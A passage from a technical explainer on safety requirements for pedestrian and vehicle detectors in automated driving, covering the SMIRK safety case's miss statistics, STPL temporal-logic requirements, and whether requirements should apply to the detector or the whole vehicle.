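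|---|---|---|
| Images with a missed pedestrian | 0.14% | 2.0% |
| Windows with two or more misses, if misses were independent | 0.002% | 0.37% |
| Windows with two or more misses, measured | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| False alarms per image | 0.21% | 0.015% |

For the detector alone, windows with several misses were about 70 times as common as they would be if misses were independent. Most misses had the same cause, since 165 of the 210 came from about a thousand images in which the pedestrian was partly hidden.

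The safety cage added another persistent error. It rejected 2,762 correct detections, and 92% of these were images of men, although men made up only a third of the pedestrians. The simulator has only a few human figures, so the cage may have repeatedly rejected a figure whose appearance was missing from the training data.

The last column also shows why a requirement must state which parts of the system it covers. The detector alone produces too many false alarms to meet SMIRK's limit of 0.1% per image, but it easily meets the requirement for sequences. With the cage, the component meets the limit on false alarms, but 2.3% of windows contain two or more misses, more than the 1% allowed by the written requirement. Borg and colleagues report that it passes, because their results table uses a limit of 3%.

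Even the stricter limit would not exclude the run of 14 misses in the earlier example. A run of that length affects 16 overlapping windows. The test contained about 152,000 windows, so a limit of 1% would allow 95 such runs. Ruling them out requires a separate limit on the longest run.

The right window also depends on the tracker. A detector that misses exactly every fifth frame satisfies SMIRK's requirement in every window, but it never detects an object six frames in a row, so a tracker with H = 6 would never create a track from its output. SMIRK avoids this problem because its radar does the tracking.

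### Writing a requirement in temporal logic

The requirement "the detector must not lose an object" does not specify which objects it covers or for how long. Engineers can instead write such requirements in temporal logic, as formulas that a program can check against a recording. Timed Quality Temporal Logic, published in 2018, can describe the classes and confidence scores of objects over successive frames, but not how objects overlap or hide one another. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) adds these relations in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). With STPL, an engineer can require that an object's box overlaps its own earlier position, so that objects do not jump across the image.

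One of their requirements is that every object in a frame must still exist in the next two frames, if these follow within a second. In a slightly simplified form, the formula is

□ ∀a@x. □((τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≤ 2) → ∃b. b = a).

We can read it from left to right:

- □ means "in this frame and every later one".
- ∀a@x means "for every object a in the current frame", and stores the time of that frame as x.
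- τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≤ 2 means "at most one second and at most two frames have passed since x".
- → ∃b. b = a means "then there is an object b with the same identity as a".

The full version applies only to objects that have just appeared. The researchers checked it on the SqueezeDet detector's output for six KITTI frames, taken at 25 frames per second. The output failed because a pedestrian with a score of 0.76 appeared in the fourth frame and was gone in the fifth. The detector also broke a rule against changes of class by labelling the same person first as a cyclist and then as a pedestrian. If a rule like this is too strict, an engineer can relax it to require the right class in four frames out of five.

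Like Kang and colleagues' assertions, the formula cannot flag an object that the detector never finds if the recording contains only the detector's output. STPL also allows recordings that include the true objects, and engineers would need these to express a limit on misses.

Most of the formulas also assume that a tracker has given each object a consistent identity. The requirement then applies to the detector and tracker together, and a violation may be due to a tracker error. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show how to write the formulas without these identities by comparing overlapping boxes of the same class, but this makes the formulas longer and the checks less exact.

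Checking arbitrary formulas can be very slow, but the researchers identify a large group that a program can check in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the length of the recording. The result applies only to that recording and does not prove anything about other drives. ISCaP does not prescribe a language for its error patterns, so engineers could write them in a temporal logic and search recordings for them automatically.

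### Which part of the system must meet the requirement?

Standards and published safety cases apply their requirements to different parts of the system:

| Document | Part of the system | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard on neural network robustness | The network | Local robustness |
| SMIRK safety case | The network and its safety cage | At most one miss in five frames, in 99% of windows |
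| STPL examples | Usually the detector and tracker | Objects that persist and keep their class |
| ISO 21448 | The vehicle function | No unreasonable risk from the limits of the intended function |

The older car safety standard ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), complements it by covering hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working detector fails to recognise a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues note that ISO 21448 sets high-level requirements for a safety case but leaves each company to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

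To fill this gap, the SMIRK team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York. AMLAS starts with the safety requirements for the whole system, derives requirements for the machine-learning component from them, and ends with tests of the component in the complete system. SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split this into a requirement to recognise pedestrians and another to reject objects unlike the training data, then set numerical limits. They adapted most of these limits from earlier work on pedestrian detection, so the limit of one miss in five frames does not come from a calculation like the one in ISCaP.

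In aviation and rail, much of the early work also focused on the component. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the challenges that a group including Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway company SNCF saw in certifying machine-learning systems. It covers only machine-learning subsystems and algorithms, except under resilience, one of its seven main challenges, where it considers the whole system. Another challenge is specifiability, the difficulty of stating what a learned component should do.

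### The case for and against component requirements

Engineers can test requirements for the detector alone before the vehicle exists, repeat the tests on the same images and trace a failure to one component. This is especially useful when they retrain the detector often, because under ISCaP they then only have to repeat the tests on single frames. The scenarios, the test data and the structure of the argument stay the same.

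A car manufacturer also needs requirements it can put in its contract with the supplier of its perception system. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give the example of whether a classifier must recognise every object within lidar range or only those above a certain size in the image. Unless the contract specifies this, the manufacturer cannot show that the supplier has failed to deliver what it promised.

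But a component requirement can become wrong even if the component stays the same. If engineers replaced the tracker in the stopped-car example with one that drops a track after a single miss, six misses could cause the crash instead of 14. With the linking expression and a miss rate of 6.7%, the risk per approach would rise from about one in 87,000 to roughly one in six. The detector would still pass every single-frame test. A new planner, a higher speed limit or weaker brakes could have a similar effect, so the safety case has to list the assumptions about the rest of the system next to the requirement, and engineers have to check them after each change.

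Ordinary accuracy scores are also a poor basis for a requirement, because they count harmless errors as well as dangerous ones. ISCaP's measure for the stopped-car pattern counts only misses of the vehicle directly ahead, so a detector that overlooks several parked cars can still get a perfect score. That is reasonable for this pattern, but not for one in which a parked car pulls out.

Engineers still need evidence about rare, persistent errors if the requirement is moved from the vehicle to the detector. To show with 95% confidence that the detector completely misses fewer than one stopped car in 80 million, they would need about 240 million approaches without such a miss, or three million hours of driving at 80 stopped cars an hour. Test images of unusual vehicles can reveal some of these errors much sooner, but only for the kinds of vehicle that someone has thought to include.
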